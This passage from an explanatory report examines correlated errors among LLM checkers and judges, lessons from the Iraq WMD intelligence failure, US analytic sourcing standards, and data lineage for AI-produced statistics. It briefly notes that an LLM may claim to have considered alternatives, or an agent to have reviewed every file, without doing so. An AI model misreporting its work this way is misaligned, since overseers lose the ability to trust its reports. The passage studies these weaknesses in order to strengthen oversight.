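The harm comes from the firm that chooses second. When both firms use the tool, this firm has to take the second name on the shared list because the first is gone. With a ranking of its own, it often gets its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee hiring two people, which can either take the second name on today's list or meet again tomorrow and rank the remaining candidates afresh. Their theorem assumes that a fresh first choice is better on average than the old list's second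 choice, and that a firm does better when the rival choosing before it is less accurate. Under these conditions, however accurate the staff are, some more accurate tool will create the trap.

The loss is often small. In the table it is less than 1%, and in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, with three firms, the value falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Another case has a loss of about 4%, though they can also construct cases where a positive total turns negative. If the tool is much more accurate than the staff, everyone gains from it. In one well-known ranking model, sharing a tool does no harm.

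The theorem also depends on competition for the same candidates. Benefits agencies don't compete for claims, so the theorem doesn't show that sharing a reporting system would raise their error rates. It applies better to watchdogs. Suppose a regulator, a newspaper and a claimants' group each have time to investigate one suspicious pattern, and all three ask the same LLM which patterns look worst. They will all work from the same list, and none of them will investigate a serious fault that the LLM ranked fifth.

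Hedden and Raghavan have since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that some objections to monoculture fail and that the rest are not decisive against it in general. They doubt, for example, that it makes people more likely to be rejected by every institution. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk there, but leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

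### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the largest set of measurements. It covers 71 LLMs' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and 349 LLMs' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 60% on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Two people answering independently would probably also share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

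On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 percentage points to how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Accuracy predicted more of this agreement. According to the paper's regression, two models from different companies that each scored one standard deviation above average would agree on about 74% of their joint errors. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An agency that replaced a weak second checker with a better one from another company would probably miss fewer errors overall, but its first checker might also have missed a larger share of the errors that remained.

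The researchers also had 20 LLMs rate résumés and then simulated employers who each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers chose LLMs at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' preferences had been random and unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap may overstate the harm. When the simulation also let applicants choose between offers, employers who all used one LLM hired the fewest of the best applicants, as the theory predicts. But employers did best with the latest LLMs, even though these made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones, because their greater accuracy made up for the loss of variety.

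Similar mistakes also affect how LLMs judge each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine LLM judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model, using a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Without this correction, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would look similar, because they would agree on at least 81% of questions.

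AI models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because accurate models tend to resemble good judges and also deserve high marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. A buyer who relied on this judge would have picked the worse model.

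Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar ones, even when they came from different developers. This is a correlation, and the researchers say they can't establish a cause without a way to make a model less similar to others while keeping it equally capable. The tests also used only multiple-choice questions and models that are now old.

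A checker can also miss more errors because the model it checks has become more capable, regardless of how similar the two are. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) used the same checker to mark mathematics answers from increasingly capable models. The checker missed a growing share of their wrong answers, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are subtler. In another experiment, the model under test got worse as it trained on a stronger model's corrections, but a dashboard based on the checker's verdicts did not show the decline. This resembles, on a small scale, the agency's April report, in which errors rose and the reported rate stayed the same.

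### Forecasts, and whether people copy them

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro's figure is about 1.3).

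That probably exaggerates how alike they are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who knew nothing and always said roughly 50% would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never spoken. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but a fair comparison would need people's errors on the same questions.

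Spiro next looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors, using 179 questions that opened before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and closed well after it. Metaculus's combined forecasts on these questions moved towards what the LLMs would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro could not distinguish the LLMs' influence from zero. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it is weak evidence that the errors did not spread. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the LLMs, so they had less reason to copy them than a busy manager would.

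The influence may instead run from people to models. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters already tended to be too confident about the same topics as the LLMs, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. But five topics are very few, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions for reasons that can't be determined from the data.

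### Similar models or hard questions

Two checkers can miss the same errors without being alike. Suppose about 167 of the agency's 1,000 wrong decisions are hard to spot and the rest are obvious. Each checker catches all the obvious errors and independently misses 60% of the hard ones. Each then misses about 100 errors, and both miss about 60 of the same ones, as in the correlated example at the start.

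Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, apply this objection to the two leaderboard studies. Garg also co-wrote one of those studies, and Raghavan helped prove the hiring theorem. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. From these estimates, it predicts how often two models would fail together if nothing else linked them. Measured against this baseline, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

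But the method has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model in the sample has the same blind spot, it will classify the question as hard and miss the shared weakness. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them seemed to vanish, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can account for any pattern of agreement. The amount of "excess" correlation therefore always depends on the baseline the analyst chooses.

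They leave the question open for HELM but do find some monoculture in the Hugging Face data, where the models grouped more by developer than by the subjects they were good at. They advise including varied models, justifying the baseline on theoretical grounds and checking the result against other reasonable baselines. Goel and colleagues' view that difficulty is a minor factor, based on similarity being only slightly higher on harder questions, now looks less certain.

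The 60 claimants lose their money under either explanation, so the agency doesn't have to settle this argument before it acts. It can plant claims with known faults and count how many get past both checkers. The explanation matters more when the agency decides what to buy. If a file lacks the fact that would expose an error, no checker that reads only the file will do better. But double payslips may be hard for LLMs to catch and easy for an experienced caseworker. A baseline built only from LLMs would classify them as hard, and managers might wrongly conclude that nobody could have caught them.

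### Several models from one set of data

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when several models trained on the same data can fail separately, and distinguishes two causes of joint failure.

In one, the data lack the relevant cases. Suppose one claim in 10,000 involves an unusual pay arrangement, and a developer trains five models on the same 10,000 claims. There is a 37% chance that the data contain no such case. If so, all five models may get such claims wrong, however often the developer retrains them. With 50,000 claims, the chance falls to 0.7%. The paper proves that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure to *γ* requires increasing the data by a factor proportional to log(1/*γ*). The researchers warn that, for cases like these, running several models without independent sources of data gives "false security".

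In the other, the data are adequate and a model fails because of random choices during training, such as its starting values. Retraining can then help, provided the training method is stable. Cohen and colleagues require that, with the same random choices, two datasets from the same source give the same prediction for a particular case with probability at least 1 − *ρ* (here *ρ* measures instability, not correlation). If a single model gets that case wrong with probability *q*, below one half, then *k* models trained on one dataset all get it wrong with probability at most

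(2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*

for at least a share 1 − √*ρ* of possible datasets. With *q* = 5%, *ρ* = 1% and five models, the limit is 0.03%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets.

Methods this stable need a great deal of data, so Cohen and colleagues usually prefer to train each model on a separate share of it. Each model may then be a little less accurate, but the models are less likely to fail together. The proofs cover models that learn to answer yes or no from a fixed dataset. The agency can't use them to determine how independent two commercial LLMs are when both were trained on much of the same public internet. The researchers leave models with shared pretrained parts to future work.

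### Other vendors, other data and people first

Buying the second checker from a different vendor helps a little. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), LLMs reviewed the same material for errors. Two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while two different models shared 37% to 46%. If each review produced ten findings, two sessions with one model would typically give about 13 distinct findings, and two models about 14. Some of the extra findings could be false alarms, and the paper presents the comparison as descriptive, not as a test. Hossain and colleagues found that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors among their judges. An agency should therefore measure how many errors two products both miss before it pays for both.

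Changing what the second checker reads can help more, depending on what is changed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* found no clear change in which errors a model caught when it was given a different context. Changing the format helped somewhat more in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), where LLMs turned programming tasks into precise formal descriptions. Among pairs of wrong descriptions, 25.2% were wrong in the same way when both used the same formal language, compared with 21.9% when they used different ones. On a second set of tasks, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

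Putting the same information in a new format does not add facts. If the agency gave its second checker the employer's payroll record instead of the deciding system's income figure, that checker could catch the cleaner's double payslip even if it ran on the same LLM as the first. A different LLM that read the same income figure would probably miss it.

The third remedy is to have people review claims before they see the AI's verdict, which makes them less likely to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the agency has five AI checkers with an error correlation of 0.6, equivalent to about 1.47 independent ones. Adding a sixth would raise that to 1.5. Adding a caseworker instead would raise it to 2.0, even if the caseworker was no more accurate than the models, provided that the caseworker's errors had a correlation of 0.2 with theirs and the agency weighted the opinions well.

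The figure of 0.2 is an assumption, and Spiro's results are a reason to check it, since LLMs may have learned some of their biases from people. If a caseworker used the same wrong income figure as the models, the correlation between the caseworker's errors and theirs might be 0.6. The caseworker would then help no more than the sixth model and would cost much more.

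## The Iraq weapons failure and the standards written after it

Human experts who rely on the same bad information can also be wrong together. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. These estimates are supposed to be the agencies' most authoritative assessments (Kerr, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004). The agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and with "moderate confidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s and had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme.

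The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) blamed the errors in the prewar estimate on a series of failures, mainly in how analysts had worked. The committee found that the estimate's conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by" the underlying intelligence, as quoted in PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, explains in detail what went wrong.

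The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq had then deceived UN inspectors for years. The commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had hidden weapons. But analysts came to presume that the weapons existed and began to require proof that they did not. When searches found nothing, some concluded that Iraq had hidden its weapons well.

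The judgement about chemical weapons relied mainly on imagery, which is weak evidence because a weapons programme can look much like an ordinary chemical industry. The agencies admitted they had "little specific information" on Iraq's stockpile, but estimated it at 100 to 500 metric tons.

### One source, a hundred reports

The judgement about biological weapons relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service, Defense HUMINT, circulated almost 100 reports from him about mobile laboratories in Iraq. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and shared the results, but refused to let Americans question him.

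Defense HUMINT regarded itself as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether to believe him. They could check whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, and they thought it was. This didn't establish that he had worked where he claimed, which Defense HUMINT was responsible for investigating.

In the estimate, the agencies attributed their judgement to "multiple sensitive sources". Apart from Curveball, each source had supplied a single report. One was a known fabricator. Defense HUMINT had warned about him in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again in July. Another source took back his story after the war.

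Circular reporting makes evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose a reader initially thinks the laboratories are as likely to exist as not, and that a source is twice as likely to report them if they exist as if they don't. Four independent reports raise the probability that they exist to 16/17, or 94%. If all four repeat one person's claim, the probability rises only to 2/3, and more repetitions don't raise it further. The WMD Commission found the same problem in the President's daily briefing, where frequent articles on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from one source.

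Some of the apparent confirmation came from Curveball's own claims. In a memorandum of December 2002, the CIA gave as one reason to trust him that US contractors had replicated his design, and added "it works". According to *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006), the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings. Even a working replica would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible. After the invasion, troops found two trailers, and Curveball said that parts in photographs of them were similar to those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

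Before the war, satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories took. Analysts dismissed this evidence and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them. In 2004 the CIA obtained travel records showing that Curveball had been abroad when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a laboratory. The CIA finally questioned him that March and withdrew his reports in May.

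### How the caveats disappeared

Layering means using the conclusion of one assessment as a premise of the next without carrying its doubts forward. The commission's account shows how US statements about biological weapons became more certain in less than two years:

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has produced biological agents, but the agencies "cannot confirm" it |
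| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production units, the CIA's director tells senators |
| October 2002 | The agencies have "high confidence" that Iraq has biological weapons |

The commission attributes the change largely to Curveball, so the later statements relied on much the same source as the first statement but left out the warning it had included.

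Layering can hide a lot of doubt. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that a source is truthful, an 80% chance that, if he is, the laboratories he described are still running, and an 80% chance that, if they are, Iraq has filled weapons. The chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%, but someone who treats the first two as settled will put it at 80%.

Doubts about Curveball also faded as they moved up the CIA. In late 2002 a representative of the foreign intelligence service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be "a fabricator". One of the division's managers then argued at a heated meeting that the CIA shouldn't rely on him. The next day, an aide to the CIA's deputy director drafted a summary that described Curveball as credible and mentioned "legitimate questions that remain". The deputy director later said he couldn't remember hearing about the division's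 doubts in any detail. The WMD Commission found that the criticism grew less pointed when people wrote it down and as it rose through the ranks. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the doubts before he used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

In Britain, Lord Butler's review found a similar problem. According to RFE/RL (2004), Butler thought the government's public dossier on Iraq might have given readers the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was. The dossier left out the intelligence chiefs' warnings about the limits of the intelligence. In a passage reproduced by the Iraq Inquiry, a later official investigation, Butler explains that most of the reports behind the British assessments were inferences, because Britain had no agents with first-hand knowledge of the weapons programmes.

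### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for weapons. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for 81-millimetre rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and were made of the same material. They were poorly suited to centrifuges. The Energy Department estimated that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of that size to produce enough uranium for one weapon a year.

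In a paper written before the estimate, the CIA reported that "some" in the intelligence agencies thought the aluminium tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons. It did not make clear that this group included the government's main nuclear experts. But it gave the title of "national experts" on conventional weapons to an Army intelligence centre that considered rockets a "highly unlikely" use. The centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets, which the Energy Department had published a year earlier.

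The CIA also told policymakers that every agency agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. This was true, but it didn't show whether Iraq wanted them for that purpose. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

The State Department's bureau recorded its dissent in the estimate, and its view appeared in the President's summary. The Energy Department dissented about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, relying on other thin evidence that included reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The CIA later withdrew those reports because they were based on forged documents. Copies of the documents had reached the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the CIA took months to examine them. The International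 Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognized the forgery as soon as it reviewed its copies. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

### Whether politicians influenced the analysts

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments, and every analyst it asked denied altering a judgement for that reason. In Britain, the Butler review found no deliberate distortion by politicians, according to the Acronym Institute.

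Others were less sure. An extract in the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the change between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The historian Hennessy recounts that Lord Hutton, a judge who led another British inquiry, thought the prime minister's press staff might have "subconsciously influenced" the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee over the dossier's wording. If so, asking people whether they felt pressure would not reveal the influence. An Energy Department analyst told the US commission there had been no political pressure, but conceded that before the war the department hadn't wanted to deny that Iraq was rebuilding its programme.

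Politicians may also have exaggerated what analysts gave them. FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* quotes Senator Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, accusing the Bush administration of presenting intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". This is compatible with the commission's finding, since analysts can overstate their evidence without pressure and politicians can then exaggerate it further.

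Career pressure may have slowed the CIA in correcting its error. Analysts who argued after the war that the agency should admit Curveball had fooled it lost their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

### What Directives 203 and 206 require

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the post of Director of National Intelligence to oversee the US intelligence agencies. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page by the director's office, the act requires someone to ensure that finished intelligence is timely, objective, free of political considerations, and based on all available sources and proper analytic methods. These became the five main standards of the office's Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015 and 2023.

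The fifth standard contains nine more specific ones, known as tradecraft standards. In the 2015 version, published as the ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), five of them correspond closely to failures over Iraq:

| What the analyst must do | What happened over Iraq |
|---|---|
| Describe how good and how credible the sources are | The estimate called Curveball "credible", meaning only that his story was technically plausible |
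| State how likely a judgement is and explain the uncertainty | The agencies had "high confidence" in a judgement based largely on one man |
| Separate evidence from assumptions and judgements | Analysts treated hidden weapons as a given |
| Assess plausible alternatives | The CIA declined to look up the rocket's specifications |
| Explain changes in judgement and report significant disagreements | The nuclear experts became "some" |

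The other four require analysts to write what is relevant to their readers, argue clearly and logically, make judgements as accurate as the evidence allows, and use pictures or charts where these help. The directive also defines probability words. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" means 80% to 95%, and "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%. The three linked judgements in the layering example are each at the top of "likely", but there is only a "roughly even chance" that all three are correct. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because confidence describes the basis for a judgement and probability describes how likely the event is.

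Directive 206, the ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source. The endnote should cite the most original source suitable for use. Analysts must also describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its access, its possible motives and whether anyone has validated it. The agency must keep a record, for at least a year, of any source that could change or disappear, such as a web page or a chat transcript.

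These rules would have made the dependence on Curveball easier to see, but a hundred endnotes to a hundred reports from one source could still look like broad support. A "source summary statement" addresses this by describing the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together and explaining which ones corroborate each other. The directive strongly encourages such statements but does not require them. Analysts must also base their descriptions of secret sources on the original reports, so they may have little to pass on if the people who collected the reports never checked the source.

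Britain adopted a simpler remedy. Since Butler's review, Joint Intelligence Committee assessments have carried a box on the front page describing the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, according to testimony in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*.

### Whether the standards work

The estimate already had some of the features that the directives now require, including confidence levels, a dissent and an admission that information on chemical weapons was scarce. So these features do not guarantee that a document's judgements are sound.

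US agencies grade samples of their own work against Directive 203. Van Gelder's *The ODNI Rating Scale* (2019) questions whether the scale they use is efficient and how it treats expertise. It also notes that the document describing the method doesn't appear to be public, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the grades. The grades are also a proxy for quality, and analysts could raise them just by learning which phrases graders like.

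A more direct test would compare analysts' use of the probability scale with what happened. If analysts call 100 events "very likely" and only 60 happen, they are overconfident, however well they describe their sources. This test requires judgements precise enough to prove wrong and someone to find out what happened.

Researchers have also tested structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to keep analysts from favouring their first idea. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the aluminium tubes, the comparison might look like this:

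| Evidence | If the tubes were for rockets | If they were for centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| They match Iraq's 1996 rockets in size and material | Expected | Surprising |
| One weapon a year would take at least 10,000 machines | Irrelevant | Surprising |
| Iraq demanded very precise manufacturing | Somewhat surprising | Somewhat surprising |
| Iraq claimed that they were for rockets | Expected | Expected, as a cover story |

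The evidence in the table favours rockets. The table also shows that Iraq's claim can't settle the matter, because Iraq would have made it either way. But the Army's rocket analysts would have left out the first row, since they didn't know the dimensions. The technique also offers little protection against circular reporting, because an analyst could enter Curveball's reports as a hundred separate rows.

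In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on the same problem. They found mixed evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured hypothesis, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Analysts trained in the technique also skipped some of its steps. One small trial can't show whether such techniques help on real cases, but it is a reason not to treat a completed table as proof of careful thinking.

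### The standards and an AI-written assessment

Suppose the head of the benefits agency asks the reporting system whether the deciding system is ready for housing claims. The reporting system writes: "We have high confidence that decisions are accurate. The 1% error rate is consistent with call records and a low rate of appeals."

Directive 206 would require the report to show where the error rate, the call records and the low number of appeals came from. The error rate comes from labels based on the deciding system's income figures. The call records are summaries of conversations in which staff read out the same figures. Few people appeal, partly because their letters present those figures as a definite reason for refusal. As with Curveball, who supported his own story, one wrong income figure can produce all three pieces of evidence.

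Source descriptions also work well in AI-written reports, because a reader can check them whoever wrote them, provided the agency keeps technical records of where its data came from. Stated probabilities work too. If the reporting system gives a 90% chance that the true error rate is below 2%, caseworkers can redo a sample of claims to find out whether the rate is that low. After checking enough such forecasts, the agency will know how far to trust a stated probability of 90%.

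Alternative explanations are also useful whoever suggests them. The reporting system's output might include the possibility that the reported rate is low because the system misses errors in irregular pay, and the managers could test this with planted claims. But the system might omit the most important alternative, and a second LLM could easily omit the same one because different models' errors are correlated.

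The standards are less useful when they concern how someone reached a judgement. Directive 203 requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and to consider contrary information. An LLM may say it "considered three alternative explanations" without having done so, just as an AI agent may falsely claim to have reviewed every file. People make false claims like these too, but writing a convincing account of work they haven't done takes them some effort, while an LLM can write one in seconds.

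However, an LLM is easier to test than an analyst, because an analyst can't forget a source and start again. The agency could have the LLM write the assessment again after removing the call summaries, and once more after adding that it had missed nine of ten planted double payslips. If it still wrote "high confidence", the managers would know that its wording didn't depend on the evidence.

The agencies also rely on people to object. Directive 203 provides an ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political influence in confidence. This might help someone like the CIA manager who opposed using Curveball. When an LLM writes a report alone, there may be no insider to object.

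### Current rules for AI in intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies already use AI tools. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) describes a chatbot that the CIA's open-source branch built to help analysts use public information. In May 2024, US intelligence agencies still had no common rules on AI and were setting their own, according to The Washington Times (2024).

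In December 2024 the director's office issued ICS 206-01, a standard on how analysts must cite public and commercial information. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines* reports that the standard covers AI-assisted services and generative AI tools. Babel Street, which sells intelligence software, gives an example citation for AI-generated text. The citation names the platform and includes the full prompt, a request for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic.

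Such a citation at least shows readers that an AI system wrote the text. But the same prompt may produce a different answer the next day, so the agency also needs to keep the original answer, as Directive 206 already requires for sources that may change. The prompt also does not show whether National Geographic supports what the AI system wrote. Analysts would have to read the articles to find out, and if the articles did support it, analysts following Directive 206 would cite them instead, as the more original source.

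The director's office followed this in January 2025 with directive 505, which covers AI in general, according to FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*. The office's archived list, the ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes directives 203, 206 and 505, under a notice that all such policies are being reviewed for compliance with "Executive direction".

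## Tracing and reproducing an AI-produced statistic

Suppose the head of the benefits agency wants to check March's error rate of 1%. An endnote like those Directive 206 requires would point her to the reporting system, but the figure also depends on 100,000 claim files and several processing steps.

Data lineage is the record of where a figure came from and every step that changed it. It would show her that the 1% is 1,000 "wrong" labels divided by 100,000 claims, and which system produced each label. Preserved raw records are the original materials, kept as the agency received them, such as the cleaner's payslips and the recording of her call. A caseworker can check a label against them. A reproducible pipeline is a series of steps, usually written as code, that gives the same figure whenever someone runs it on the same data. Rerunning it would show whether the 1% follows from the labels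 or came from a spreadsheet error.

An agency may be able to trace a statistic but not reproduce it, because its records lead to a file that it has deleted. It can also have code that produces the same result of 1% every time from data whose origin nobody remembers.

### Finding one bad batch

To trace the 1% months later, the agency has to store more than the labels:

| What to keep | What a later reader can learn from it |
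|---|---|
| Claim files as received | What the claimant really sent |
| Figures that the deciding system extracted | Whether an error arose before the labelling |
| Exact model version, and the service that ran it | Which labels came from the same model |
| The full prompt, meaning the instructions and the material the LLM received | What the LLM could take into account |
| Settings, such as how much randomness the LLM may use | Whether a rerun should give the same answer |
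| Every output, including failed and repeated attempts | Whether someone kept only the answers they liked |
| Human edits, with names and reasons | Whether a label came from the LLM or a person |
| The code that calculates the rate | Which claims the rate includes |
| The date and time of each step | What happened before and after a change |

Suppose a claimant wins an appeal in June, and a caseworker wants to know why the March report counted the refusal of his claim as right. The stored records show that the reporting system labelled the decision on 12 March, in a batch of 4,000, using version 7 of its prompt. Every other batch used version 6. The system labelled eight decisions in the 12 March batch as wrong (0.2%), compared with 992 of the 96,000 in the other batches (about 1%).

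The caseworker compares the two prompts and finds that version 7 lacks an instruction about childcare costs. She reruns the batch with version 6, and the system labels 60 decisions as wrong, including the original eight. March's error rate rises only from 1% to 1.05%, but caseworkers can review 52 more decisions. Without the prompt versions, she would have known about one of those 52 and had no easy way to find the rest.

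### Entities, activities and agents

The agency, its suppliers and the tax office may each hold part of this trail, so a common format helps. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published one called PROV in April 2013. Dublin Core describes it as deliberately domain-neutral, so it can cover genomics, journalism or government data.

PROV has three basic categories. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a dataset or a chart. An activity uses entities and generates new ones. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software with some responsibility for an activity. In an example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She can learn which files to compare and whom to ask from the chart's provenance record. The chart was drawn from figures grouped by region, which were produced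 from a government dataset and a list of regions. Derek, who works for Chart Generators Inc, grouped the figures and drew the chart.

The cleaner's claim would look like this:

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payslips | Two scanned payslips | Income figure | Deciding system |
| Decide the claim | Income figure, eligibility rules | Refusal | Deciding system |
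| Label the decision | Income figure, refusal, prompt | Label "right" | Reporting system |
| Calculate the rate | 100,000 labels, code | 1% | The agency's analyst |

Anyone who traces the 1% back to its source can see that the reporting system used the income figure, not the payslips. Both systems missed the same error because they relied on that figure, and tracing the statistic reveals this shared input before anyone knows that the refusal was wrong.

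A PROV record is only someone's account of what happened, and whoever writes it can leave out or invent steps. Having ordinary software log each step as it runs is therefore safer than having an LLM describe the steps afterwards.

Cryptographic hashes make later changes easier to detect. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string. If the agency stores a file's hash in March, anyone can recompute it in June and compare the two. Someone could replace both the file and its hash, so the agency can link the records by including each hash in the calculation of the next:

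*h*ₙ = *H*(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Anyone who alters record 500 must recompute every later hash. If a regulator received the last hash at the end of March, the recomputed hash won't match it. But hashes can't reveal that a record was false when the agency stored it.

### Reproducible pipelines in government

Government statisticians had trouble reproducing figures long before LLMs. An analyst who copies numbers between spreadsheets can paste March's total into April's row and leave no trace. In 2017 two UK government bodies developed "reproducible analytical pipelines" to reduce this risk. The Government Analysis Function's *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP)* lists the minimum requirements. Analysts must keep manual steps to a minimum and document any that remain. They must use open-source software, preferably R or Python, and version-control software, which records who changed the code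 and when. Colleagues must review the work. The pipeline should be open to anyone, but if its content is confidential, analysts may share it only within their organisation.

Progress has been uneven. The Government Analysis Function's *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP) strategy* (2022) reports that analysts often waited months for the software they needed, and that some teams wrote code but left out version control and testing. Analysts also couldn't reproduce earlier work when nobody had kept old versions of the source data. The benefits agency would have this problem if it overwrote a claim's record after each successful appeal, because the code for March's error rate might still run in June but would use different data.

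The UK probably has little experience of running an LLM inside a reproducible pipeline. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026*, AI is still used in official statistics mainly for research, testing and administrative support. The regulator also reports that the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs much of Britain's benefits system, plans to use reproducible pipelines more.

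Statistical offices prefer open-source software because outsiders can read the method and run it. A draft charter from UNECE, the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, calls such software "essential for modern statistical production". Outsiders can't do this with an LLM that a company runs on its own servers. Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues warn in *Generative AI and official statistics* (2024) that it is hard to trace such a system's outputs back to its inputs, and that offices may become dependent on one vendor. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are closer to open-source software because an agency can archive a copy with its code.

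### Different answers to the same request

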